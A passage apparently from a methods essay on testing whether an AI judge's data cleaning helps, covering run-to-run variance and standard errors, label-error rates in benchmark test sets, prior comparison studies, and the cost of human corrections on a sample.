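Each version also needs several training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, and each version has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

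σ × √(2/*n*)

With a σ of 0.5 points and five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, so a difference of less than about 0.7 points could easily be chance. The 0.5-point advantage from the judge's choice in the example would then be too small to rely on. The average gain over the five undisputed comparisons in Betala and colleagues' tests was 0.26 BLEU points, and confirming a gain that small would take about 30 runs of each version.

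People should check the whole test set without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Only 51% of the labels its algorithm flagged were wrong, so correcting the test sets automatically would not have been a safe substitute for human checks. Evaluators should also report results separately for each type of question and include enough unusual examples to show whether deletion or rewriting has harmed the model's performance on them.

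Nahum and colleagues come closest to the full comparison. They tested every version except human corrections, but their labels were binary. Xu and colleagues compared original, deleted and rewritten data for images, but did not include random rewrites or human corrections. Gou and colleagues had the right answers to use in place of human corrections, but did not have a corrector.

Human corrections are the most expensive part of the comparison, but a developer can run all of it on a sample. In a sample of 10,000 of Betala and colleagues' translated captions, native speakers would have to correct about 1,700, compared with nearly 20,000 in the full dataset.
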